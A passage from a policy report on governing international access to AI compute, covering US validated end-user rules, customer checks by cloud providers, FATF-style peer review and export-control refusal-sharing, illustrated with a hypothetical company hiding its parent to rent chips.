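The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) requires an operator that applies for this authorization to list its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it, and to disclose its ties to companies on US restricted lists. The operator must also describe its security and estimate how much compute each intended use requires. Its national government must assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology will be safe and secure.

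Officials from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce decide on the application. Approval requires a unanimous vote, but a majority vote can remove a company (BIS's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*). Approved operators accept inspections by American officials and may have to promise not to supply computing power above set limits to companies or countries of concern. Twice a year, they report their chips, how they use them, and who their customers are.

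The programme is evidence that governments can combine customer lists, inspections and regular reports in one scheme. But the host government gives assurances without getting a matching right to inspect American data centres or see who their customers are.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added stricter conditions. Under BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, some operators would have needed a formal arrangement between their government and the United States, and could have lost their status if either government ended the arrangement. Operators also had to show that nobody in China controlled or influenced them. The guidelines were still in the published regulations in August 2026, but it is unclear whether they survived the removal of most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November.

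There is little sign that operators have used the programme. BIS said its regulations would give the name and location of each approved data centre, but it is hard to find any that has been approved. The 2025 policy changes may have put applicants off.

Companies also know that approval can end quickly. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (September 2025) removed Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese chip factories and a former Intel plant from the older part of the programme. The decision took effect about four months later. The committee procedure that covers these factories also covers data centres.

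The United States has written a separate list of approved recipients for the United Arab Emirates. Since July 2026, Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and subsidiaries of certain American hyperscalers have been able to receive advanced chips without a licence (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026)). Everyone else there still needs a licence, so the United States has recognised a few organisations rather than Emirati law. The two AI companies will lose their automatic approval on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies", a phrase the rule does not define. Morgan Lewis expects the arrangement to be a template for other Gulf states.

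A company's approval does not extend to its customers. The Emirati list does not override US export rules on end uses and end users, which, according to Morrison Foerster, include the November rule on remote access. An approved data centre in Abu Dhabi would therefore presumably still need a licence to rent the 30,000 chips to Ternwick.

### What allied states would have to change

None of the American partners in the table appears to have a general law that requires providers to establish who is renting compute and who owns the customer. Sanctions laws may oblige providers to turn away particular customers, but that duty is narrower. India has imposed a wider one since 2022, requiring cloud and data-centre companies to record each customer's validated name and address, ownership and purpose in renting the service, and to keep those records for five years.

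| Jurisdiction | Sending customer data to a foreign authority | What chip policy already asks for |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A foreign order alone is not enough; the provider needs a basis in EU law or an international agreement | A 2025 joint statement with the United States plans security requirements in line with American ones |
| United Kingdom | Similar law; an agreement with the United States covers data for investigating serious crime, not routine checks | No known agreement on compute customers |
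| Japan | Generally needs consent or a basis in Japanese law | A non-binding 2025 technology agreement with the United States |
| South Korea | Needs consent, a treaty or another ground in Korean law | A non-binding 2025 technology agreement with the United States |
| Gulf states | Rules vary by country, and by free zone within the Emirates | US approvals have come with security and reporting conditions |
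| Singapore | Personal data needs comparable protection abroad | US licence for most advanced chips; talks on "trusted access" |
| Malaysia | Similar to Singapore | US licence for most advanced chips; Malaysia's own permit for re-exporting American AI chips |

The chip arrangements mostly concern where the hardware goes and how operators protect it. Malaysia's permit, for example, helps officials find out whether a chip has left the country, but not whether a company in Shanghai is using it over the internet.

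Each ally would therefore need a law requiring providers to identify large customers and record their owners, an authority with the power to inspect those providers, and a legal basis for sending files and alerts abroad. Data-protection law covers the names of Ternwick's founders and the IP addresses of its engineers, but generally not company information such as the number of chips Ternwick rents. Much of this company information is commercially secret, so each ally's law should also limit what the receiving government may do with it.

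The United States would have to change its rules too, because it has no general customer check for a partner to recognise. American officials would also have to say when a check under Polish or Japanese law meets the due-diligence requirement in the November rule, and accept that allies might want to inspect American providers in return.

### Where checks are weakest

When member states accept each other's customer checks, a mistake in one country can affect all of them. A customer who gets past a careless provider can then use chips in every member state, rather than only those in the provider's country.

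Suppose ten countries accept one another's customer checks. Nine of them detect a hidden parent company 90% of the time, and the tenth detects it 40% of the time. The average detection rate is 85%, but a customer with a hidden parent who knows this will apply in the tenth country and get through 60% of the time.

Raising the tenth country to 90% would not solve the problem if customers could keep trying. If each country's check were independent of the others, the chance of getting past at least one would be

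1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

The true figure would be lower, because a forged document that fails in one country is likely to fail in the next. Still, the calculation is a strong reason to share refusals. If the first refusal counted everywhere, the customer's chance would return to 10%. But an honest company that one provider refused by mistake would also be barred from all ten countries, so a shared refusal should trigger a closer check rather than an automatic ban.

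A group could also stop customers from choosing where to apply by requiring companies to pass the check in the country of their ultimate parent. Companies with a parent outside the group would have to pass a new check wherever they rented chips. This would work well for Longmere if it admitted owning Ternwick, but the rule depends on knowing who owns the customer, which a dishonest customer would hide.

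Limiting acceptance by customer size looks more promising. Providers could accept foreign checks for customers with fewer than about 2,400 H100s, the number that could reach 10^25 FLOP in four months, and do their own checks on larger customers. These larger customers are few, and they spend so much that a second check would cost little in comparison. An agreement would still help with them by giving each government access to the evidence and alerts in other countries' files, while leaving it free to draw its own conclusions.

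Members would also need a way to detect when a country enforces its rules carelessly, such as peer review, and they would have to be willing to suspend that country. A threat of suspension is harder to carry out against a large market or a military ally.

### Who answers for a wrong clearance

If the Polish reseller clears Ternwick but misses Longmere, the American hyperscaler might argue that it relied on an official arrangement. Current US export law would give that argument little support. Morgan Lewis notes that even when the recipient is on the Emirati list, an exporter can break the law if it proceeds while aware of a high probability of a violation.

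Under the FATF's approach, the hyperscaler would remain fully responsible for checks done by its partners. This would give it a strong reason to choose careful partners, but an almost equally strong reason to disregard their checks and repeat them itself. Complete immunity would be worse, because the hyperscaler could send every customer who might fail a careful check to the reseller with the weakest checks.

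It would make more sense to hold each company responsible for what it could have known. The reseller would answer for the documents and the search for owners, and the hyperscaler for warning signs in its own records, such as engineers logging in from Shanghai or an order far too large for the company that placed it. However, the reseller might not be able to pay a large fine. The maximum fine in the 2024 Commerce proposal would be about $350 million on Ternwick's contract. Resellers that handle orders of this size would need insurance or a financial guarantee before other countries accepted their checks.

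A customer who lost access by mistake would also need a remedy. Under mutual recognition, an American provider might close a Portuguese company's account because of an alert from Poland, and the American and Polish governments might each tell the company to complain to the other. The authority that issued the alert should have to hear the appeal, and any correction should go to every provider that received the alert.

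## Peer review of national rules on the model of the Financial Action Task Force

If American companies were to rely on Polish customer checks, the US government would first want evidence that Polish officials enforce them. Governments have the same problem with money laundering, because banks handle payments that began in other countries. Through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), they send experts to examine one another's laws and enforcement, and publish the names of countries with serious weaknesses. Nobody reviews compute rules this way yet, but researchers proposed a version for AI in 2023, and others took up the idea in 2026.

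### How the FATF reviews a country

The FATF's 40 recommendations describe the laws and institutions a country needs against money laundering and terrorist financing, including customer checks at banks. They are not a treaty, so parliaments do not have to ratify them and no court can enforce them. Even so, 205 jurisdictions have committed to them, according to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*. Most of these jurisdictions belong to one of nine regional bodies that carry out the same reviews.

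*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the timetable for the FATF's peer review, called a mutual evaluation. The FATF's secretariat sets the dates at least six months before assessors visit the country. It then assembles a team of about five experts from other countries, including at least one specialist in each of law, finance and law enforcement. The country sends them its laws, statistics and other evidence, and they spend about ten working days there. At least 27 weeks later, the FATF's members discuss the draft report and settle its final wording at a plenary meeting.

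For each recommendation, FATF assessors rate a country's "technical compliance", meaning whether the necessary laws and institutions exist. They separately rate "effectiveness" on 11 outcomes, from low to high. One outcome is that criminals cannot hide behind companies and the authorities can find out who owns a company. The country has to prove that its system is effective, so a government with excellent laws but no evidence that anyone applies them should get a poor effectiveness rating.

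A new round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. Each country now receives a list of the most important improvements to make within three years, according to the published outcomes of the FATF's June plenary (FATF 2026).

Countries with the most serious weaknesses may go on one of two public lists, which the FATF updates every February, June and October. Countries on the grey list have promised to carry out an action plan by agreed dates while the FATF monitors them. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June 2026. The black list has three countries on it. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to check customers and transactions more closely for Myanmar (Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026)).

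### Monaco's four and a half years

Monaco went through the whole process. Moneyval, the regional body for much of Europe, sent assessors in early 2022 and published their report in January 2023. The assessors found Monaco weak at prosecuting money laundering and confiscating the proceeds. A country with poor ratings normally has a year to improve before the FATF considers listing it, and Monaco passed new laws in that time.

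The FATF put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024. The action plan was mostly about results. Monaco had to ask other countries more often to seize criminal assets, punish firms that broke the rules, and give its investigators and courts more staff. *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026) reported that the reforms had received a preliminary pass by June 2026, but that assessors still had to confirm them on site. The FATF removed Monaco from the list on 30 October 2026, together with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

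Vietnam, on the FATF's grey list since 2023, was not removed. The FATF warned it about slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

### What a listing costs

Grey-listing imposes no legal restrictions, but it could still hurt a country if foreign banks and investors decided that dealing with it had become too risky or too much work. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, tested this in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), using quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used lasso, a machine-learning method, to choose which other influences on investment to control for. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF listed a country. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and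 other flows such as bank loans all declined.

Lagarda and Verastegui's newer study, for the Inter-American Development Bank, finds a much smaller drop in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Their data cover 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF grey-listed at some point. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when the FATF published each listing, which a country's general economic problems would not normally cause at exactly that moment. Only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list.

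Evidence from payments is similar. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, by Collin, Cook and Soramäki, uses records from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange transfers. It finds that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change.

Other researchers doubt that investors pay attention to the lists at all. In 2019 the political scientist Julia Morse found that listing a country reduced its banks' cross-border liabilities, which are mainly foreign deposits and debt. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, noticed that her analysis included only 10 of the 47 listed countries, because data on the control variables were missing for the rest. When they dropped those variables so that they could include all 47, the effect disappeared. Dropping them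 makes this a weaker test of cause and effect, but doing the same for the original 10 countries barely changed Morse's result, so the choice of countries seems to matter.

A listing probably does reduce the money flowing into many countries, but nobody knows by how much. The evidence is also a weak guide to how a rich country would respond, because Lagarda and Verastegui found that the drop was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Most of the world's AI chips are in rich countries and China.

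None of these studies measures whether grey-listing reduces money laundering. The ratings suggest that the FATF has changed laws far more than results. In a 2022 report, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% had low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other private firms prevented money laundering, the area most similar to customer checks by compute providers. An earlier edition of the Basel AML Index, a ranking of money-laundering risk, put average effectiveness at 28%, down from 30% in 2021. In the Basel Institute on Governance's *Basel AML Index* (2025), the average risk score had improved only from 5.30 to 5.28 out of 10.

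### What assessors of compute rules would look at

Five recommendations would cover most of the common standard for compute, far fewer than the Financial Action Task Force's 40. Reviewers would test whether each country's law meets each recommendation and, separately, whether it achieves the intended results.

| Recommendation | What the law should require | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|
| Identify large customers | Full ownership chain for any customer above a set capacity | Share of sampled files that correctly name the ultimate parent |
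| Report large training runs | Matching forms from provider and developer | Share of forms that match, and explanations for the rest |
| Supervise providers | An authority that can inspect and fine them | Faults that inspectors found and providers fixed |
| Account for chips | A register of large clusters | Agreement between the register, sales records and a physical count |
| Help other countries | A legal basis for sending files and alerts | Days taken to answer a foreign request |

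An assessment team would need an investigator, a cloud engineer and an export-control lawyer. In Poland, it could read the regulator's inspection reports, interview compliance staff and pick customer files at random from the reseller. It would need billing records and ownership documents, but not the customer's code or model. If Ternwick's file ended with the managing director in Lisbon, the assessors would ask why nobody had found Longmere. Poland could then be rated well for its law but poorly for its results.

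Assessors would find it harder to measure results than in banking, where they can count convictions and confiscated assets. Secret training runs above 10^26 FLOP are likely to be very rare because few organisations can afford them. If Poland had never caught one, it might have excellent supervision, poor supervision or no offenders. Counting the reports that providers file would not show which was true, because providers could raise the number by reporting innocent customers.

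Assessors could get better evidence by placing test orders through invented companies with hidden parent companies. Suppose a careful country detects 90% of hidden parents and a careless one detects 40%, as in the earlier example of ten countries that accept one another's checks. In ten test orders each, the careful country would miss one on average and the careless country would miss six. If the assessors failed any country that missed four or more, they would wrongly fail the careful country about 1% of the time and wrongly pass the careless one about 5% of the time. A fairly small number of tests could therefore identify the weakest members, if the tests were realistic and independent.

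Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and wrote to thousands of firms that set up shell companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Similar test orders for compute would be harder, since nobody can convincingly pretend to want 30,000 chips without a deposit and weeks of negotiation. They would work better for orders of around 1,000 chips, which are also the orders that a customer might split among several providers.

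Counting chips would help with large clusters. If a country had imported 200,000 advanced chips and its providers could account for only 150,000, the assessors would know something was wrong even if they hadn't found an illegal training run.

### Chips and cloud markets as the penalty

Grey-listing affects banking partly by triggering routine procedures. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks use country-risk categories in automated compliance systems and typically update them when the FATF publishes its list. A newly listed country may then face extra questions, lower credit limits or the loss of its links to foreign banks, although the FATF has not ordered any of these measures.

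Chip sellers and hyperscalers could use a list of countries with weak compute rules in the same way. They might check the end user of every large order from a country on the grey list. If a country is on the black list, governments could stop exports of advanced chips to it and bar its cloud companies from serving customers in member states. Members could also stop accepting the country's customer checks, which would be the mildest penalty and the easiest to reverse.

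Losing access to new chips would hurt a listed country more slowly than losing banking links, because its existing data centres would keep running. A country that had just filled them with new chips could ignore a ban for a year or two. Sellers might also overreact. Nvidia's sellers reportedly went much further than the US rule on remote access required, and they might cut off every data centre in a grey-listed country. The incomplete recovery in banking suggests that some sellers would be slow to return.

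### Jurisdictional certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest proposal, jurisdictional certification, which is based partly on the FATF model. States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries for their oversight of AI companies. Governments would still supervise the companies themselves. The IAIO would check that each country had adopted the international standards and could enforce them. It would probably use outcome tests like the FATF's 11.

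Trager and colleagues suggest, as one possible standard, that governments license large models, the companies that train them and the data centres they use. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for all the chips they bought, protect models from theft, turn away unlicensed developers, and report customers who trained frontier models. If the chips are H100s, that threshold is slightly above the limit in the US rule of November 2026. The example threshold for models, 10^24 FLOP, is out of date, since Ternwick's cluster would pass it in little more than a day, but Trager and colleagues expect it to change over time.

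Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and they could refuse to export AI chips to those countries. The import ban looks very hard to enforce because a customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped design a car. The chip export ban is more practical because chips are physical goods and few companies make advanced ones.

Under the plan, a country might have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. International agreements often fail because no country wants to be the first to punish an offender. Here the restrictions would apply by default, and members would have to agree to stop them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this needs more political will at the start, and that the system could break down if a large market left.

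The plan is also meant to protect trade secrets. International inspectors at a frontier AI company could learn valuable training methods, so the company's own government would supervise it and the IAIO would assess only that supervision. Two of the 12 authors worked for Microsoft, which would benefit from this arrangement, but the arrangement also makes the plan easier for the United States and China to accept. However, assessors would depend heavily on what each government chose to show them. Test orders and chip counts could reduce that dependence somewhat without exposing training methods.

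### Two arguments from 2026

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. She chaired the FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. She writes that states built nuclear weapons at identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Under her proposal, governments would agree on the risks and on criteria for results, and panels of public- and private-sector experts would then assess states and companies. Those that met the criteria would gain trust and market access, while the others would face rising costs. She considers a US-China understanding essential, with a wider coalition such as the G20 to put pressure on everyone else.

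Her point about facilities is weaker for compute than for AI in general, because a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find. She is more persuasive about speed, since governments can adopt standards like the FATF's without waiting decades for a treaty. She says the FATF changed behaviour "at scale", but the ratings support this much more for legislation than for enforcement. She does not say what the rising costs would be, or who would impose them on the United States or China.

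Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (July 2026) responds to the June G7 summit, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body. It recommends that governments accept the offer only if they and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable, as those of the FATF and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision are in practice. The commentary is mainly about how AI companies treat competitors and customers, and does not discuss checks on who rents compute.

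The Brookings commentary overstates how strict the FATF is. It claims that countries that failed to comply were blacklisted, but only three countries are on the black list, and most countries with poor ratings for results are on neither the black list nor the grey list. It also says the Basel Committee was created after the 2008 financial crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974. Still, its basic argument is sound, because a company can ignore a voluntary standard whenever a contract is valuable enough. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors.

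### Box-ticking and political lists

The FATF's record is the best evidence for the criticism that peer review encourages box-ticking. A government can copy a model law, open a small office before the assessors arrive and neglect it afterwards. The FATF has rated results separately from formal compliance for more than a decade, and those ratings remain poor. Some governments have also used its rules as a pretext for restricting charities.

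Compute should be easier to review than finance because there are far fewer companies to check. A country may have hundreds of banks and thousands of lawyers and estate agents who fall under the FATF's rules, but only a handful of providers that could host a frontier training run. Assessors could visit all these providers instead of relying on the regulator's summary. Resellers would remain a weak point because there are more of them and they can open or close quickly.

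Keeping politics out of the lists is harder. In 2025 Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* classed only three listed places as part of the Global North: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Two have since left the list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine. In June 2026 Russia was still suspended but was on neither list. An earlier blacklist, begun in 2000, named more than 20 jurisdictions in about two years. Case-Ruchala and Nance write that members suspended it after 2006, largely because the World Bank and the IMF strongly criticised the process.

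Members have occasionally put pressure on one another too. Before the first blacklist, persistent failings in Austria and Turkey led them to develop a procedure for warning and possibly expelling a member. A compute agreement could go further by automatically listing any country with poor ratings unless a large majority voted against it. This rule would soon raise the question of listing the United States, which still has no general requirement to check customers and would therefore fail the first recommendation. Other governments would have little reason to respect a list that made an exception for it.

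### Poor countries and slow reviews

Peer review could also be a heavy burden on countries with few officials to spare. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) notes that most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator and many lack even basic data-protection laws. He expects most states to reject binding rules unless they also get access to compute, because the countries that already have the technology would otherwise seem to be shutting out the rest.

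Trager and colleagues would let the IAIO monitor companies for governments that asked for help, leaving the penalties to those governments. The FATF has also tried to reduce the burden on the least developed countries, deciding in 2024 that it would normally no longer consider them for listing unless they posed a significant risk. Reviews of compute rules could skip countries without large clusters, which would exempt most poor countries until someone built a large data centre there.

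Stauffacher prefers a different precedent from finance: after 2008, governments agreed on stricter common rules only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. He would limit binding AI rules to models that used roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and were far more capable than earlier ones. This would keep the burden small, though customer checks would still need a threshold based on computing capacity.

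The slowness of the process is a more serious problem. Monaco spent 28 months on the grey list. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases about fortyfold in that time. Ternwick could finish seven four-month training runs in the same period. A country scheduled for review near the end of the six-year round might also go unexamined for years while its data centres multiplied.

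Peer review could keep pace with AI partly because reviewers would examine the checks on customers, which change more slowly than AI models do. Finding out who owns a customer such as Ternwick will take much the same work in 2030 as it does now. Members could update the thresholds separately, and could combine a full review every few years with yearly test orders, quarterly chip counts and an urgent review within weeks of a serious failure. This would be much faster than the FATF's process, but it would require permanent staff and governments willing to admit assessors at short notice.

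### A penalty that Washington controls

If the main penalty is losing access to advanced chips, the government that controls their export decides whether to apply it. The United States could keep chips from a country that passed its review, or sell them to an ally that failed. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be a necessary condition for receiving chips, but probably not a sufficient one. A government in Southeast Asia might spend two years improving its supervision and still be refused chips. To make the reward credible, the United States would have to promise in advance that countries with good ratings would get chips on better terms, but it has shown little interest in giving up that much discretion.

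The penalty would also weaken as Chinese chips improved. Restricting access to foreign cloud markets could remain effective for longer, because a provider in a listed country would still want American, European and Japanese customers even if it could buy its hardware from China. But losing those customers would do little harm to a provider that mainly served its own government or domestic companies. In finance, too, the toughest penalties have failed against determined states such as Iran and North Korea, which have spent well over a decade on the FATF's black list without satisfying its demands.

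Peer review may not depend entirely on penalties. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite researchers who attribute much of the FATF's influence to embarrassment, shared expertise and officials who come to see money laundering as important. If they are right, published ratings could improve weak supervision even in countries that do not need American chips. China, which joined the FATF in 2007, has let foreign assessors examine its banking rules, although its cloud providers would be far more sensitive.

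## What export-control regimes show about coordinated screening

Peer review could show whether Poland supervises its compute providers well, but a Polish provider would still not know that a provider in Singapore had refused the same customer a week earlier. Export-control officials have faced this problem for decades, because a buyer who can't get sensitive equipment in one country usually tries another. Supplier states have therefore formed export-control regimes, groups that agree on which goods to control and warn one another about refusals, but none of these regimes covers customers who rent compute.

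### How the regimes work

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, has the widest scope. It covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products and technology that also have military uses). Its members agree on two control lists, and the dual-use list has more than 1,000 items, including some lasers, sensors and computers. Each member writes the lists into its own law, so companies need a licence to export anything on them. Each government decides its own licence applications, without a vote by the members on individual sales.

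Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement report, at least every six months, certain licences they have refused for buyers outside the arrangement. Such a notice does not oblige other members to refuse a similar sale, according to WTO's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, which the arrangement's secretariat wrote. For sensitive dual-use items, a member that approves a sale another member refused in the past three years must tell the others, but can do so after issuing the licence.

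The Nuclear Suppliers Group is stricter. It grew out of talks among seven countries in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device. If one member has refused a dual-use export, another member must consult it before approving that export (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). This no-undercut rule is meant to stop one country's exporters from picking up business that another country gave up for security reasons. Members need only consult, so the second country can still approve the sale, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation presents the rule as a way for every member to refuse the same buyer.

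The Australia Group coordinates controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Its no-undercut rule applies to "essentially identical" exports. The *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (Australia Group, 2015) define these as exports of the same chemical or biological agent, or similar equipment, to the same recipient.

| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group |
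|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 42 | 48 | 43, including the EU |
| After one member refuses a sale | Others may approve it | Others must consult before approving it | Others must consult before approving it |
| Russia | Member | Member | Not a member |
| China | Not a member | Member since 2004 | Not a member |

### A refusal notice for compute customers

Suppose that Ternwick tells a provider in Singapore it has no parent company, but the provider discovers that Longmere is its parent and refuses the order. Under a system similar to export-control regimes, the provider would report the refusal to Singapore's authority, along with Ternwick's registration number, its ownership chain, the number of chips it wanted and the reason for the refusal. The authority would then notify the other members. If Ternwick next applied to a Polish reseller, the reseller would have to wait until Polish officials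 had consulted Singapore.

Governments refuse export licences, but here compute providers would refuse customers, often for ordinary reasons such as bad credit or a shortage of chips. The authority would need to filter out those refusals and check the evidence for the rest. Otherwise, a careless provider could harm an honest company's business in every member state.

The Australia Group's definition of an identical sale would also be too narrow. Ternwick could ask for 20,000 chips the second time, or Longmere could apply through another subsidiary. A notice should therefore apply to the whole corporate group, whatever the size of the next order.

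Consultation could achieve most of what an automatic ban would. In the earlier example of ten countries that each detected 90% of hidden parents, counting the first refusal everywhere cut a persistent customer's chance of getting through from 65% to 10%. If a notice instead made the other nine countries look harder, so that they detected the parent 99% of the time, the customer's chance would be

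0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.99^9) ≈ 18%.

An honest company that one provider had wrongly refused could still rent its chips elsewhere.

The regimes also have catch-all rules, which let a government stop the export of an unlisted item if it may be meant for a weapons programme. The Australia Group exempts these refusals from its no-undercut rule, but a compute agreement should probably cover the equivalent refusals in its own. A provider might refuse a customer because something looks wrong, even though the order is too small to require a full check. Longmere would place orders of that size if it split a job among ten subsidiaries.

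The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines go further for the most sensitive technology, calling for restraint towards a country if more than one member has recently refused exports to organisations there (Nuclear Suppliers Group). Compute providers could likewise look more closely at new customers if several others from the same country had failed the check, without waiting years for a peer review.

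A shared list of refusals would contain sensitive business information. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest using private set intersection, a cryptographic method, to catch customers who split their work among providers. It lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The same method could let a provider check an applicant against other providers' refusals without seeing all of them.

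Coordinated screening need not cost much to run. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan handles its paperwork, Germany hosts its website, and the United States runs its information-sharing system. Since most large compute providers are American, other governments might want someone other than the United States to hold the files for a compute screening system.

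### Consensus, Russia and China

All three regimes decide by consensus, so Russia can block any change to the Wassenaar lists. Members have still agreed on some updates since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* slightly overstates the case when it says that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since then. In 2025, members revised entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, and removed some temperature sensors (the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025)). But they could not agree on controls for quantum computing, one of the technologies that governments most wanted to add.

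Disputes over membership and procedure have also held up the regimes. Russia has reportedly kept Montenegro out of Wassenaar (The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reports that the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missiles and drones, held no annual meeting in 2025 because its members could not agree on who would chair it.

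Updates can be slow even without a veto. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took three years to review its lists and agree on 54 amendments. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the regime's members agreed in 2013 to control hacking and surveillance tools, but the United States did not propose rules to implement this until 2015. The next year it accepted that the control-list entry needed renegotiation.

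The Wassenaar Arrangement has no formal way to enforce compliance, and nobody inspects how its members handle export licences. The Nuclear Suppliers Group relies on inspectors, but they check the buyers. Since 1992, its members have sold nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if those states accept international inspections of all their nuclear activities, apart from an exception for India in 2008. A compute agreement could similarly require data centres to accept inspections before they receive advanced chips.

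Still, the regimes have lasted. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that nobody seriously tried to dismantle them in 2025, despite the strain. A veto stops new entries but leaves the existing lists in force, and members still exchange information about risky sales. Requiring consensus is therefore a much bigger problem for a threshold that needs frequent updates than for a system of refusal notices.

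As a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China already accepts a no-undercut rule for nuclear exports. The precedent is useful but imperfect, because China is a nuclear supplier and rarely the buyer whom other members refuse, whereas many of the customers that American and allied compute providers turn away would be Chinese.

### Why lists of goods fit rented compute badly

Export-control lists describe objects, such as chips above a certain speed, and an exporter needs a licence to send a listed object out of the country. When a customer abroad rents chips in Poland, only the results leave the country. The risk also depends on how many chips the customer uses and for how long, which a list entry for a chip doesn't cover.

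Heim and Egan, who made this comparison in a 2023 comment to the US government, think rented compute is easier to control than hardware. A chip seller knows the first buyer but has little control over what happens to the chip afterwards, while a cloud company can measure a customer's use every day and cut it off at any time. Export licensing doesn't use this advantage because the government normally decides once, before delivery. Customer checks have to continue for as long as the customer uses the chips.

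Export controls cover more than physical goods. The Australia Group covers "intangible transfers", such as sending technical know-how by email, and asks members to control illicit brokering, in which a middleman arranges a sale. EU law treats sending listed software or technology abroad electronically as an export. Computing power is hard to classify as either software or technology, since the customer may bring its own software and learn nothing about how the chip works.

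States have no common position on whether cloud access is an export. The United States long advised that it was not, and its November 2026 rule still controls the chips rather than the service. The EU, Britain and Japan do not seem to have taken clear public positions on rented AI chips. Even if the EU did treat cloud access as an export, Ternwick would escape the controls, because Portugal and Poland are in the same customs territory and most dual-use goods move between them without a licence. An agreement would do better to regulate the supply of compute directly, wherever the customer is.

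Most proposals for international AI agreements also concentrate on hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that seven would register where chips are, but only two would have compute providers check their customers and only one would restrict cloud access for states outside the agreement.

### Controls without Russia

Several governments have responded to Russia's vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement by adopting the blocked controls themselves. Britain introduced national controls on emerging technologies in 2024, and the United States expanded its own on quantum computing and chipmaking equipment (EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*). Diplomats call this approach "Wassenaar minus one". The United States and its allies also discussed excluding Russia from the arrangement, according to WorldECR's *US, allies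 explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024).

The EU took longer because its members had to agree on a legal route. The European Commission raised the problem in January 2024, some member states passed national controls in the meantime, and the Commission adopted a common list in September 2025. It treated the blocked items as commitments EU governments had accepted within Wassenaar, although Wassenaar had never listed them (Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026)). The next update added some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The EU published the update on 19 November 2026, the day the US rule on remote access took effect.

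EU law also lets one member state require licences for items on another's national list (Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026)). A compute agreement could offer the same quicker option by letting any member apply another's stricter threshold without waiting for the rest.

Chipmaking equipment is a good test of how quickly allies can align their controls. The United States restricted sales to China in October 2022. Japan's controls took effect about nine months later, in July 2023, and the Netherlands' about eleven months later, in September. Conditions were favourable because only three governments and a handful of manufacturers mattered, and because the Dutch acted under American pressure, as Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* notes.

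The three governments did not stay aligned for long. The United States extended its controls to some older machines in late 2023, and the Dutch did not follow until September 2024. In July 2026, *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi 2026) was still urging Washington to rally its partners. Customer checks would probably take longer to align, because most allies would need new laws and would have many more companies to supervise.

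### Pax Silica

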